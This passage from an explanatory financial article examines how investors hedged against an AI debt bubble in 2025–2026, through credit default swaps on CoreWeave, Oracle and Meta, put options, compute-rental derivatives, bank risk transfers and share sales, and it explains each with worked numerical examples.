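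The result also depends on the recovery rate, which nobody knows before a default. By convention, dealers assume 40% for ordinary unsecured debt and 20% for debt that ranks below it, according to *Clearing CDS for lift-off*. Assuming a 20% recovery for CoreWeave's bondholders would lower the intensity to 13.6% a year and the chance of default within five years to 49%. A lower recovery rate implies a lower chance of default because each default would cost the seller more, so the same spread would cover fewer defaults.

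There is reason to expect a recovery of less than 40% from CoreWeave. In November it was planning a secured loan, worth $4.5 billion according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026). Those lenders would have first claim on its chips and on Meta's payments, ahead of the unsecured bondholders. The auction price also tends to follow the cheapest qualifying debt, and a lower price means a larger payout to the buyers of protection.

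Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence, quoted by Cailian Press, said that once a spread passes 1,000 basis points, traders focus on how much bondholders will recover rather than the chance of default. CoreWeave's bonds hadn't reached that point in mid-October. Those due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar, which makes sense only if investors thought CoreWeave had a good chance of paying.

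By 25 November the spread had reached 1,314 basis points. At that spread and a 40% recovery rate, the formula gives a default probability of about 67%, close to the 68% that Prior reported.

The larger companies look much safer on the same measure. With a 40% recovery rate, Oracle's spread of 322 basis points on 19 October implies a default intensity of 5.4% a year and about a 23.5% chance of default within five years. Meta's spread of 108 basis points implies an intensity of 1.8% a year and about a 9% chance of default over the same period.

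### Why 60% is not a forecast

The formula assumes that the seller charges only enough to cover the average loss. Real sellers want more, because they could lose a lot of money at a bad time. A default by CoreWeave would probably come when AI shares were falling and other borrowers were in trouble too. Buyers are willing to pay extra for the same reason, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires.

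The formula gives what economists call risk-neutral probabilities, the chances of default that would make the price fair to someone who didn't mind taking risks. The real chance of default is usually lower. Hull and White use risk-neutral probabilities to value swaps, as does the textbook appendix *Valuation of Credit Default Swaps*.

The pension fund in the earlier example put Oracle's chance of default at 5% and its average loss at $300,000. Suppose the fund also owns a lot of technology shares, which would fall if Oracle defaulted, so it is willing to pay $600,000 for five years of protection. That is a spread of 120 basis points, which the formula converts to a chance of default of about 9.5%, even though the fund still believes the chance is 5%.

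A shortage of sellers can also raise the price. Jim Caron of Morgan Stanley Investment Management said some buyers in October were bondholders, but others wanted a cheap way to protect their technology shares. Manish Kabra, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, said protecting the most volatile shares directly had become extremely expensive. If these investors push Oracle's spread from 300 to 322 basis points, the implied chance of default rises from 22% to 23.5% without any new information about Oracle.

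The market for these swaps also depends heavily on a few dealers. Bank of America alone had more than 30% of the market in contracts on top AI companies, according to *Credit derivatives house of the year* (2026), an awards article by the trade publication Risk.net. When a market has few dealers, one bank's reluctance to take on more risk can move the price. Nolan said large swings within a day showed how uncertain the market was, and that the companies' tangled finances had added a "complexity premium" to the price.

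A shortage of swap sellers probably doesn't explain much of CoreWeave's spread, because its bonds carry a similar premium for the risk. If Treasuries yielded about 5% in October, as they did in early December, the bonds' 15% yield included about 10 percentage points for that risk, close to the swap spread of 10.9%. The two markets attract different buyers, so the two figures would probably differ more if a rush for swaps had badly distorted the price.

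Research on older bonds gives a rough idea of how much to subtract. In *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, Giesecke, Longstaff, Schaefer and colleagues (2011) studied American corporate bonds from 1866 to 2008 and found that the extra yield investors received was, on average, about twice what they lost through defaults. About half of that extra yield therefore covered expected losses, and the rest paid for bearing risk and other costs.

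The default rate implied by bond prices exceeds the actual rate by a much larger multiple for safe companies than for risky ones. *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2005) compared implied rates with how often companies had actually defaulted since 1970. For A-rated companies, the implied rate was about ten times the actual one. It was about five times as high in the lowest investment-grade category, just above junk, and 1.2 to 1.3 times as high for the riskiest companies.

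If AI companies' swaps overstate the risk of default by the same factors, Meta's chance of default within five years would fall from 9% to about 1%, using the factor for A-rated companies. Oracle's would fall from 23.5% to about 5%, using the factor for the lowest investment grade. CoreWeave's would still be a little over 50%, using the factors for the riskiest companies and a recovery rate of 40%. Expected defaults would then account for most of the price of protection on CoreWeave but only a small part of the price on Meta.

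These adjustments rely on averages from several decades and many industries, and AI companies may not behave like the average borrower. They buy similar chips, serve many of the same customers and invest in one another, so they could get into financial trouble at the same time. Hull and White's method for valuing swaps assumes that the chance of default and the recovery rate are independent. But if CoreWeave failed because the rent for AI chips had collapsed, its own chips would be worth less, so its bondholders would recover less.

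## Who has been buying default insurance on AI companies, and how much?

At the start of 2025, hardly anybody insured against a default by the largest American technology companies, because the companies still paid for most of their data centres themselves. That autumn they began to borrow heavily. In December 2025, Jacobin reported a 90% rise in trading of credit default swaps. Wealth Professional's *Investors love the AI upside and pay up to guard the downside* attributes that figure to the Financial Times.

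### How the market began

Between September and early December 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and two other companies issued $120 billion of bonds, according to IFR's *Taking a position* (2025). When Meta announced a $30 billion bond sale in late October, so many investors asked for protection against default that a regular market in Meta credit default swaps formed within hours. A market in CoreWeave swaps had formed in late September, and one in Nvidia swaps followed in mid-November. Before these markets formed, an investor could negotiate a one-off contract with a bank but had no daily market prices to check it against.

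The number of dealers quoting prices for protection on Alphabet rose from one in July 2025 to six by the end of the year, according to The Star's *AI boom sparks Big Tech debt fears, derivatives market surges* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Bankers who had worked on the bond sales told IFR that none of this was worrying, because any large company that borrows regularly ends up with a swaps market. That is a good explanation for why the market appeared, but not for why prices kept rising afterwards.

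Swaps on Oracle have existed since at least 2007, but they used to trade much less. *Volumes and most active names in credit derivatives*, by the data firm Clarus, ranks American companies by number of swap trades. Oracle rose from 53rd in March 2025 to second in September, with 113 trades. A later edition ranked it first in March 2026, with 311 trades. That is about 14 per working day, a lot for this market.

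Barclays estimated that $4.2 billion of Oracle swaps traded in the six weeks to 7 November 2025, compared with less than $200 million in the same weeks of 2024, according to IndexBox's *Investors Hedge Tech AI Debt as Companies Borrow Billions* (2025). Longport's *CDS revival?* cites Barclays data showing that swaps on all individual companies totaled about $93 billion over the same six weeks, up only 6%. Oracle therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the market's growth, with less than 5% of its volume.

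### Trading in 2026

Trading volume includes every purchase and sale, so it can be high even if investors end up with little protection. Suppose a bank buys $10 million of protection on Oracle from a dealer, and the dealer buys the same protection from a hedge fund. The gross amount outstanding is $20 million, but the net amount is $10 million because the dealer's two contracts cancel out. The net amount is the most that sellers as a group could owe if Oracle defaulted and its bonds became worthless.

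DTCC, a company that processes financial trades, keeps records of about 98% of the world's credit default swaps. In late March 2026, investors held $6.0 billion of net protection on Oracle, more than on any other company and nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to DTCC's *CDS Top 15 Report* (2026). Gross protection on Oracle was $23.0 billion. Bank of America was second, with $5.9 billion net, and most of the rest of the top 15 were also banks. SoftBank was the only other company on the list with a large bet on AI, and net protection on its debt had grown by only 26% in a year.

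There was much less protection on the other hyperscalers. In February, The Star reported net amounts of about $895 million on Alphabet and $687 million on Meta.

Trading kept growing that winter. Swaps on Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle worth $4.6 billion traded in the first quarter of 2026, six times as much as a year earlier, according to Gulf Times' *Hyperscaler debt flood brings credit derivatives bonanza*. The figures come from DTCC, which counts any trade of more than $5 million as $5 million. A dealer told Bloomberg in February that trades of $20 million to $50 million were normal for many of these companies, so the true total was probably much higher. The cap may also explain why Barclays' estimate for Oracle alone over six weeks of 2025 is almost as large as DTCC's for all three companies over a quarter.

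The largest jump came in late summer. Hedgeweek reported that swap trading on Morgan Stanley's seven companies averaged less than $2 billion a week in July 2026 and more than $9 billion a week in September. Marcetic cited this rise.

Some of that increase may be seasonal. Around 20 September each year, the main CDS indices, contracts that cover many borrowers at once, switch to new versions, and investors close old positions and open new ones. The two weeks around a switch usually account for between a quarter and nearly half of index trading in that calendar quarter, according to *CDS Market Dynamics* (2026), a study by ISDA, the industry's trade association. That would make an average week in September about 1.4 to 3 times as busy as a week in July. New five-year contracts on single companies also get a later end date in September, so trading in them may peak then too. But even a threefold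 seasonal effect would leave much of the rise unexplained.

### How large is the market?

Morgan Stanley's September figure of $9 billion a week is less than 1% of average weekly CDS trading in the first half of 2026, and about 14% of the average for swaps on single borrowers, including governments. ISDA counted $27.4 trillion of CDS trading in that half, or about $1 trillion a week, nearly all of it in indices. Single-borrower swaps averaged about $65 billion a week. The comparison is rough because Morgan Stanley and ISDA may count trades differently.

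The growth was also confined to swaps on a few AI companies, at least until June. ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Half of 2026 and the Second Quarter of 2026 Review*, which covers trades reported in the United States, found that overall trading in swaps on individual companies had fallen since the first half of 2025.

Most AI debt has no insurance. *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, a Chinese news report by 赵, says Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of safer American corporate debt in July 2026. The $6.0 billion of net protection from March would cover about 5% of them. Net protection on Oracle, Alphabet and Meta totaled $7.6 billion early in the year, less than 2% of the $466 billion that companies had borrowed for AI in 2026 by October.

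These net amounts all predate the September surge and may have grown a lot since. But even if protection on Oracle had increased fivefold, it would cover only about a quarter of those bonds. The $466 billion figure is also uncertain. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs had already counted $489 billion by late July. Goldman presumably used a broader definition of AI debt.

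### Prices from November 2025 to December 2026

The London hedge fund Altana Wealth bought five-year protection on Oracle in 2025 at about 50 basis points. By mid-November the price had risen to 80 basis points, the highest in about two years, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that it was 144 at the start of 2026. In February it was about 160.

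Oracle's spread reached 198 basis points in late March and again in mid-July. The second time, the rating agency S&P had just cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk, because Oracle needed to spend more on AI upfront than S&P had expected. Investors were also worried that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, would take business from OpenAI, one of Oracle's largest customers. By late July the spread was 212 basis points.

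The sharpest rise came in October, when Oracle's spread rose 26 basis points overnight to 288 on the 15th and was at 322 four days later. The table compares Oracle with other companies that month. The chances of default for December 2025 come from IFR, and those for October are calculated with the formula from the previous section, using a recovery rate of 40%. Both columns overstate the real risk, especially for the safest companies.

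| Company | Spread in mid-October 2026 (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years, December 2025 | The same, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 101 | 4% | 8% |
| Meta | 108 | 5% | 9% |
| SpaceX | 226 | No regular market | 17% |
| Oracle | 322 | 10% | 24% |
| SoftBank | 424 | – | 30% |
| CoreWeave | about 1,090 | 48% | 60% |

The price of default insurance on CoreWeave had implied roughly even odds of default since December 2025, when the company could still sell bonds without difficulty. The implied risk roughly doubled for Nvidia and Meta and more than doubled for Oracle, but protection on Nvidia and Meta remained cheap because their risk had started so low.

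The price of default insurance on Oracle kept rising after Jacobin's article. The spread reached 356 basis points on 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reported that it rose 21 points on 4 December to about 385. That was almost eight times what Altana had paid. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% the same day on the news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target.

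### Were the October prices a record?

Reuters said spreads for Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia hit record highs in October, but a Wall Street Journal report said the cost of protection was the highest since 2021.

Reuters is almost certainly right about Oracle. Oracle's swaps have traded for nearly 20 years, including during the 2008 financial crisis. ICE recorded a new high in July 2026, S&P Global in October and Markit in December.

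A record means much less for the newer contracts, because Nvidia and Meta had had regular swaps markets for only about a year, and SpaceX's had opened in late June at about 110 basis points. None of the three had a regular market in 2021, so the Journal's comparison can't refer to any of them alone. It may describe a broader group of companies.

### Why the broad index hardly reacts

Investors can also buy protection on an index of 125 North American companies with good credit ratings. In May 2026 this cost about 52 basis points a year, according to Gulf Times, while protection on Meta cost 73. Meta's credit rating was four steps above the index average, so on ratings alone its protection should have been cheaper. By October the cost of protection on Meta had risen by another 35 basis points.

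The index is a poor measure of worries about AI because it gives every company the same weight. If the spreads of Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, which are all in the index, each rose by 35 basis points and nothing else changed, the index would rise by less than one basis point. It may barely move in a month when several AI companies' spreads reach records. A steady index still suggests that investors don't fear an AI crash would hurt borrowers in every industry, because that fear would raise spreads across the index.

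Investors have been buying swaps on single companies partly because the index is a weak hedge. Gregory Peters, co-chief investment officer of the bond manager PGIM Fixed Income, told Bloomberg in February that index protection wasn't enough for investors with so much hyperscaler debt. A fund that owns $100 million of Meta's bonds would get very little from an index contract if only Meta got into trouble.

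Even so, Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg data, reported that trading in the American corporate indices had already passed the total for all of 2025 by 20 October. Investors use these contracts to hedge against many risks, including recessions and changes in interest rates, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is related to AI.

### The buyers

Banks were among the largest buyers in the first half of 2026. A bank that agrees to finance a data centre usually plans to sell most of the loan to other investors. Matt McQueen, a senior executive at Bank of America, told Bloomberg that these sales might soon take nine to 12 months instead of three. Until the sale, the bank bears the risk, which it can reduce with swaps.

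Banks also limit how much they can lose on any one company. Suppose a bank's limit for Meta is $5 billion and it has already lent that much. If it buys $500 million of protection, it can lend Meta another $500 million or so and earn the fees. So a bank may buy protection to do more business with Meta, whatever it thinks of the AI boom.

A bank can lose money on Meta without lending to it. If Meta borrows in euros, it may sign a contract with a bank to swap the payments into dollars. If exchange rates then move in the bank's favor, Meta could owe it a large sum, which the bank would lose if Meta defaulted. Banks have teams called credit valuation adjustment desks that often manage this risk by buying credit default swaps. Matt Mandell, who runs Bank of America's trading in American single-company swaps, said that much of the demand came from these desks. Their purchases should grow as hyperscalers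 borrow more in euros, pounds and yen.

Bondholders buy swaps to protect the bonds they own or, as Kedrosky argued in 2025, so that they can buy more.

Mandell had noticed more share investors buying hyperscaler swaps by May, and this group had become more prominent by October. According to Wallstreetcn, managers of share funds and mixed funds were joining a market that had mainly served credit specialists. Put options, which give the right to sell a share at a fixed price, were the more expensive alternative. A swap on Meta is an indirect substitute. It gains value if bad news about AI makes lenders nervous while pushing down Meta's shares, but it may not if the shares fall for a reason that doesn't threaten Meta's ability to repay its debt.

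Other buyers are betting that spreads will widen. In May, Morgan Stanley strategists Vishwas Patkar and Joyce Jiang recommended buying protection on hyperscalers and selling it on the broad index. At May prices, an investor would have paid $73,000 a year for $10 million of protection on Meta and received $52,000 for selling the same amount on the index. The trade costs $21,000 a year and can make money if Meta's credit worsens relative to that of other companies, even without a crash or a rise in the average price of protection.

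Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of these groups. DTCC's public tables list the amounts and the number of contracts for each company, but not who holds them or why. Most of what outsiders know about the buyers comes from dealers and fund managers who talk to reporters. Bank of America's traders see a large share of the market, but they earn money from it, which gives them a reason to describe demand as strong.

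The categories also overlap. A bond fund that owns $50 million of Oracle's debt and buys $80 million of protection is hedging with $50 million of it and betting with the other $30 million. The September figures don't show how much of the trading came from new buyers and how much from earlier buyers, such as Altana, who could now sell their protection at a large profit.

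## How else are investors protecting themselves?

Shareholders who want more direct protection than a credit default swap usually buy put options. Owners of AI chips can now insure their rental income, and banks are looking for investors to share the losses on data-centre loans. A few fund managers have sold their AI shares.

### Put options

A put option gives the buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. The seller of the put keeps the premium and has to buy the share at that price if the buyer asks.

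Suppose an investor owns a share worth $100 and pays $4 for a three-month put with a strike price of $90. If the share falls to $70, the investor can still sell it for $90, losing $10 on the share plus the $4 premium, or $14 instead of $30. If the share stays at $100, the put expires worthless. Four such puts a year cost $16, so the share has to rise by about 16% a year for the investor to break even.

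The put saves the investor money only if the share ends up below $86. At $88, for example, it pays $2 but has cost $4.

An investor who finds this too expensive can pay for the put by selling a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy the share at a fixed price, called the strike price. In return, the investor gives up any gains above that price. Selling a call with a strike price of $110 for $4 would cover the whole cost of the put. Buying the put and selling the call together is called a collar. The table shows what the investor gains or loses over the three months.

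| Share price at the end | Share alone | Share and put | Share and collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $30 gain | $26 gain | $10 gain |
| $100 | No change | $4 loss | No change |
| $88 | $12 loss | $14 loss | $10 loss |
| $70 | $30 loss | $14 loss | $10 loss |
| $40 | $60 loss | $14 loss | $10 loss |

The collar looks better than the put in every row except the first. But AI shares have often risen by 30% or more, and a collar would have cost its owner most of that gain. It suits people who are already rich from their shares and mainly want to protect that wealth.

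Many investors have large gains to protect. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 92% between October 2022 and the start of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 31 October, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that demand for protection was strong among people with large gains on technology shares. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* quotes one of the Journal's sources, Stephen Solaka of Gateway Investment Advisers. Solaka says some of these shareholders have become so rich that they are leaving their jobs to hedge their shares.

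They have to quit because some technology companies restrict their employees' trades. An employee whose salary and savings both depend on one company has a good reason to hedge even if they are optimistic about AI. Tax can be another reason to hedge instead of selling. Someone who bought a share for $10 and sells it for $100 owes tax on the $90 gain. At a rate of 20%, the tax is $18, slightly more than a year of puts costs in the example. Buying puts instead only postpones the tax, but some people prefer to pay it later.

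The report's timing may slightly exaggerate the demand for protection. It came out the day after a selloff that cut the value of technology companies by more than $1 trillion, and investors often look for protection just after losses.

#### CoreWeave puts

Trading in puts on CoreWeave reached record levels in October and stayed high, The Jerusalem Post reports, citing data from the exchange operator Cboe. Some of the puts that attracted attention had a strike price of $35 and ran until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Investors Seek AI Hedges as Tech Stocks Fall*. CoreWeave's shares were at $55.16 on 30 October, so they would have to fall about 37% before the right to sell at $35 was worth using.

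A shareholder who buys this put bears the first $20 of any loss. The put works like car insurance that covers a wrecked car but not a dented door. If it cost $7 (an invented figure), a buyer who owned no shares and held it to the end would make money only if the share price fell below $28, roughly half its October level. They could also sell the put earlier at a profit if other investors became more worried about CoreWeave.

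Record trading in these puts doesn't show how many buyers were hedging. The Journal's report treats the trade as part of the search for protection. But in mid-October, after CoreWeave's shares had fallen 15%, *私人信贷泡沫担忧升温! CoreWeave(CRWV.US)重挫15%后交易员买入“泡沫看跌期权”押注进一步下跌* (2026), a Chinese market report from 中金在线, described traders buying puts to bet on a further fall.

Some buyers may own CoreWeave's bonds instead of its shares. If the company went bankrupt, its shares would probably be worth very little, and the put would pay almost $35. But the put and the bonds could also both rise if CoreWeave sold a huge number of new shares to repay its debts. Its lenders would be safer, but existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company and the share price might fall.

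#### Why puts on AI shares are expensive

The price of a put depends heavily on how much the share moves. Suppose a $100 share has a 10% chance of ending at $70 and otherwise stays above $90. A put at $90 then pays $20 one time in ten, or $2 on average. If the chance of the fall doubles to 20%, the average payout doubles to $4, and sellers raise the premium. This is why Kabra, the Société Générale strategist, called protection on the most volatile shares extremely expensive in October. Shareholders who wait for bad news before hedging will usually pay more.

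Heavy demand for protection had begun months earlier. In June, weak revenue at Broadcom set off a one-day fall of $1.3 trillion in the value of chip companies, although Broadcom's AI business was still growing substantially. The Next Web reported record buying of puts on chip shares around that time by traders who kept their shares, "staying long and paying for insurance".

Large investors were also buying more complicated puts. According to Parker, in *Wall Street Hedges The AI Rally With Lookback Puts*, traders at Bank of America and UBS said in May that their clients wanted protection against a reversal without missing the rally. Two products were popular:

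- **Lookback puts.** In a simple version, the holder can sell at the highest price the share reached during the contract. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $150 and then drops to $110. An ordinary put at $90 pays nothing, but the lookback put pays $40. It costs more because it also protects gains that the investor hasn't made yet.
- **Puts on custom baskets.** The investor picks a group of shares and insures their average price. If one $100 share falls to $70 while another rises to $130, the average is still $100 and a basket put at $90 pays nothing, whereas a separate put on the first share would pay $20. The basket is cheaper for that reason, but it still works if all the AI shares fall together.

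A lookback put costs extra because it also protects further gains, so someone who expected a crash soon would have little reason to buy one. Its popularity in May suggests that these clients thought the shares might keep rising for a while.

### Contracts on the price of computing power

A neocloud can lose money even when demand for AI is growing, if the supply of chips grows faster and rents fall. Puts on AI shares are an imprecise hedge against this, so several trading firms are developing contracts with payouts based on chip rents.

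The best known is Jump Trading, which has begun to offer contracts that would let owners of Nvidia chips lock in a minimum rental price. The contracts are over-the-counter, meaning the two sides negotiate directly instead of trading on an exchange. EconoTimes reports that Jump was checking whether potential customers could meet their side of the deal. Another trading firm, Susquehanna, had heard from data centres and privately held neoclouds that wanted to reduce the risk from the chips they own.

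The company with the $1 billion loan from earlier planned to earn $350 million a year in rent and needed about $314 million to cover its running costs and loan payments. Suppose it pays $20 million a year for such a contract, which tops up its rent to $315 million whenever the market price is too low to bring in that much.

| Rents | Yearly result without the contract | Yearly result with the contract |
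|---|---|---|
| As planned | $36 million gain | $16 million gain |
| 15% lower | $16 million loss | $19 million loss |
| 40% lower | $104 million loss | $19 million loss |

The contract costs the company more than half its profit in a normal year and doesn't help in a slightly bad one. In a very bad year, it could keep the company's loss manageable and prevent bankruptcy. Lenders would like that, so they might also charge less interest. If they charged 7% with the contract and 9% without it, the company would save about $13 million a year in loan payments, or two-thirds of the premium.

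#### Who takes the other side

Some companies would instead lose money if rents rose, such as an AI developer that needs to rent thousands of chips next year. The developer could agree on a price of $4 an hour with a chip owner. If the market price turned out to be $3, the developer would pay the owner $1 for each hour, and if it was $5, the owner would pay the developer $1. Both could fix their price in advance this way without having an opinion about a bubble.

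The investment firm Galaxy Digital describes AI labs as the natural buyers in this market, according to McMurray, in *The impending boom of compute trading markets*. The natural sellers are hyperscalers, neoclouds and others that own a lot of chips and aren't sure how they will use them. Trading firms such as Jump trade with both groups and try to profit from the difference in price. In October, Jump hired the founders of Itô Markets, a platform for trading chip rentals, to run its new desk. Jump's president, Dave Olsen, told the Journal that people could want insurance without expecting prices to fall. Jump sells that insurance, but the developer in the example shows why he is right.

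#### A market that has barely started

Exchanges want to offer simpler contracts that anyone can trade. In August, the exchange operator CME planned to launch futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). A future commits both sides to a price for a later date. A chip owner who sells one is protected if rents fall but, unlike the owner of a price floor, doesn't benefit if they rise.

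CME missed the 5 October launch date because it could not get approval in time from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, according to Campbell in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions about these contracts by the end of October. Commodity brokers were preparing to sell the contracts anyway, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*.

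One difficulty is measuring the rent. Oil of a given grade is much the same whoever sells it, but the price of renting a chip depends on the length of the lease, the speed of the network and the reliability of the data centre. A contract needs an index that combines all these deals into one number. *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test* (Wong and Graham, 2026) compares the new market with two past cases of manipulation. Bank employees manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, to profit from contracts that depended on it. In the 1950s two traders bought up most of the onions in Chicago to control the price, and Congress banned onion futures. If only a few deals determine the index, a company whose contract pays out when rents are low could lower the index by renting out some of its chips cheaply, and gain far more on the contract than it lost in rent.

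Even an accurate index may not match what a particular company earns. Suppose a neocloud owns chips from 2023 and buys a contract on the B200. If customers abandon old chips for new ones, its rents could halve while the B200's price stays high, and the contract would pay nothing. CoreWeave has already agreed prices with many of its customers, so it would benefit from a price floor mainly if a customer such as OpenAI stopped paying and it had to rent out the same chips again in a weak market.

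The deals so far are small. On 18 November, *Hyperbolic executes first customised OTC option* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that Hyperbolic, a platform for computing power, had hedged $5 million of rental revenue from B200 chips, with Luxor Technology as the counterparty. CoreWeave brings in that much revenue about every three hours.

Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, believes that computing power will overtake crude oil as the world's largest commodity. He also co-founded an exchange for computing power, so his prediction is partly a sales pitch. For now, most owners of AI chips have no practical way to insure their rental income on a large scale. These contracts are weak evidence of what investors feared in 2026, even if the trading firms are right about future demand.

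### Banks and their data-centre loans

Banks have a larger and more urgent problem because they have lent so much for data centres that some are reaching their own lending limits. The bonds they would normally sell to pass on the risk have also fallen in price. One answer is a significant risk transfer, in which a bank keeps its loans but pays outside investors to bear part of any losses.

Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to data centres. Investors give it $100 million to hold for five years, and the bank pays them 10% a year, or $10 million. If all the borrowers repay, the investors get their $100 million back. If the bank loses $40 million on the loans, the investors get $60 million back. If it loses $250 million, the investors lose their entire $100 million and the bank bears the other $150 million.

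The deal also lets the bank lend more, whatever its opinion of AI. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. If they required $100 million for these loans before the deal and $20 million after it, the deal would free $80 million. At the same ratio as before, that would support another $800 million of loans. The bank is therefore paying the $10 million a year partly for insurance and partly to be able to lend more.

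Banks use these deals for many kinds of loans, so a risk transfer on data-centre loans is not in itself a sign of panic. In November 2026, Santander and Goldman Sachs were preparing two that covered ordinary loans to companies around the world, according to Hedgeweek's *Santander and Goldman Sachs prepare SRT deals backed by corporate loans*.

Several banks discussed such transfers that autumn:

- HSBC held early talks in September about loans of more than $1 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure, according to 金融界's *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* (2026), a Chinese news report. It adds that more and more banks were considering similar deals.
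- BBVA, a Spanish bank, was talking to investors in November about a deal that involved roughly $547 million of data-centre loans.
- JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup were looking for investors at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers*.

All four banks were still seeking or negotiating with investors when these reports came out, so the price they would pay was unknown. JPMorgan and Citigroup wanted to make room for more AI lending, and banks often tidy up their balance sheets at the end of the year. Both were also taking part in a $6.6 billion loan connected to Bridge Data Centres. A bank that expected AI lending to collapse soon would be unlikely to use the money it had freed to make more AI loans.

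But data-centre loans are harder to insure this way than most. A typical risk transfer covers a large number of loans to companies in different industries, so a few defaults cause modest losses. The $1 billion in the example might consist of five loans of $200 million each. If one borrower defaulted and the bank recovered 60% of its money, the loss would be $80 million, which would use up most of the investors' $100 million. A second such default would bring the total to $160 million, and AI companies are likely to get into trouble together. Investors who understand this will charge more than they would to insure a varied pool of loans.

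#### Selling the loans

A bank can remove the whole risk by selling the loan. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankernas AI-larm* that, in August, a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley was planning to pass on $15 billion of debt for a data centre in Hubbard, Texas, by refinancing it in the bond market as soon as the borrower had drawn the loans. Google is backing the project, and Anthropic has leased the site.

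Colliander took this as evidence that lenders no longer wanted AI debt on their books. But banks usually sell most of a data-centre loan anyway, so the plan alone is weak evidence. The price buyers will pay is more informative. HSBC received only about 85 cents on the dollar when it sold a $300 million position in the financing of an Oracle data centre for Stargate, OpenAI's building programme.

That is $45 million less than the borrower owed. If the loan paid 7% interest and had five years left (both invented figures), a buyer paying 85 cents on the dollar would earn about 11% a year. HSBC accepted a certain 15% loss to avoid a possible larger one. This is much closer to what Marcetic described than a risk transfer is, but it is only one sale by one bank.

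### What insurers are doing

Marcetic's photo caption lists insurers among the people whose behaviour shows that AI's finances don't add up. Insurers have become more cautious about AI, but mainly because of a different risk.

In September, Allen (2026) warned in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that companies might hesitate to use AI if insurers wouldn't cover it. Allen, who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, proposed four policies to help build a market for AI insurance.

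This kind of insurance covers harm that AI might cause. If a hospital's AI system misses tumours in 500 scans, the patients could sue, and the hospital's insurer might have to pay. An insurer that refuses to cover such mistakes is worried about lawsuits, not about whether Oracle can repay its bonds. If AI succeeds commercially and every hospital uses it, AI companies will find it easier to repay their debts, but insurers will face more claims.

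Insurers are also large investors, because they invest customers' premiums until they pay claims. Some of them seem to be taking on more AI risk. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, described how private credit companies, which lend outside the banking system, had become important owners of AI-related assets. Many of their parent companies also own life insurers, and Dayen accuses them of using those insurers as a dumping ground for bad loans.

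When a life insurer buys data-centre debt from its own parent, its managers may be doing so because the parent wants to sell it, not because they have judged it as a sceptical outsider would. Including insurers therefore adds little to Marcetic's argument. Their reluctance to cover AI's mistakes is not evidence of a bubble, and their investments point against one.

### Selling AI shares

The simplest protection is to own fewer AI shares. Investors who sell pay no premium and don't need anyone else to honour a contract. The strongest evidence of such selling comes from fund managers who have announced what they sold and why. Tangermann relays two examples from the Financial Times in *Terrified Investors Are Bracing for an AI Bubble “Reckoning”*.

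GQG Partners, an investment firm, had sold all its shares in the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) by early November 2025. Its chair, Rajiv Jain, said the firm sold because the risk of "an AI bubble blow-up" was growing. The fund Blue Whale Growth sold its shares in Microsoft and Meta in the second quarter of 2025. Its chief investment officer, Stephen Yiu, was concerned about the return on some of the companies' investments and called some valuations "insane", especially those of unlisted companies.

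These sales support Marcetic more directly than most of the trading in puts or swaps, because both managers said they sold over doubts about AI. But these are only two firms, and they sold about a year before Marcetic's article, so their sales can't explain a change of mood in October 2026.

Much of the other coverage consists of opinions. Vincent Mortier of Amundi, a large European fund manager, said the market clearly had excesses but that it was hard to know which companies would lose and when. Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, saw the early stages of a bubble. Helen Jewell of BlackRock did not think there was one. None of these statements shows that anybody sold shares. The same is true of what most of the fund managers interviewed by Bloomberg in December 2025 said. One of them, Eric Clark of the Rational Dynamic Brands Fund, warned that with trillions of dollars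 in a few companies, investors would all try to leave at once. That is an argument for selling early, but Clark didn't say the fund had done so.

#### Rotation

Investors who sell AI shares often buy shares in other industries, which is known as rotation. They commonly choose defensive shares, which are shares in companies such as food producers and drug makers, whose customers keep buying in a recession.

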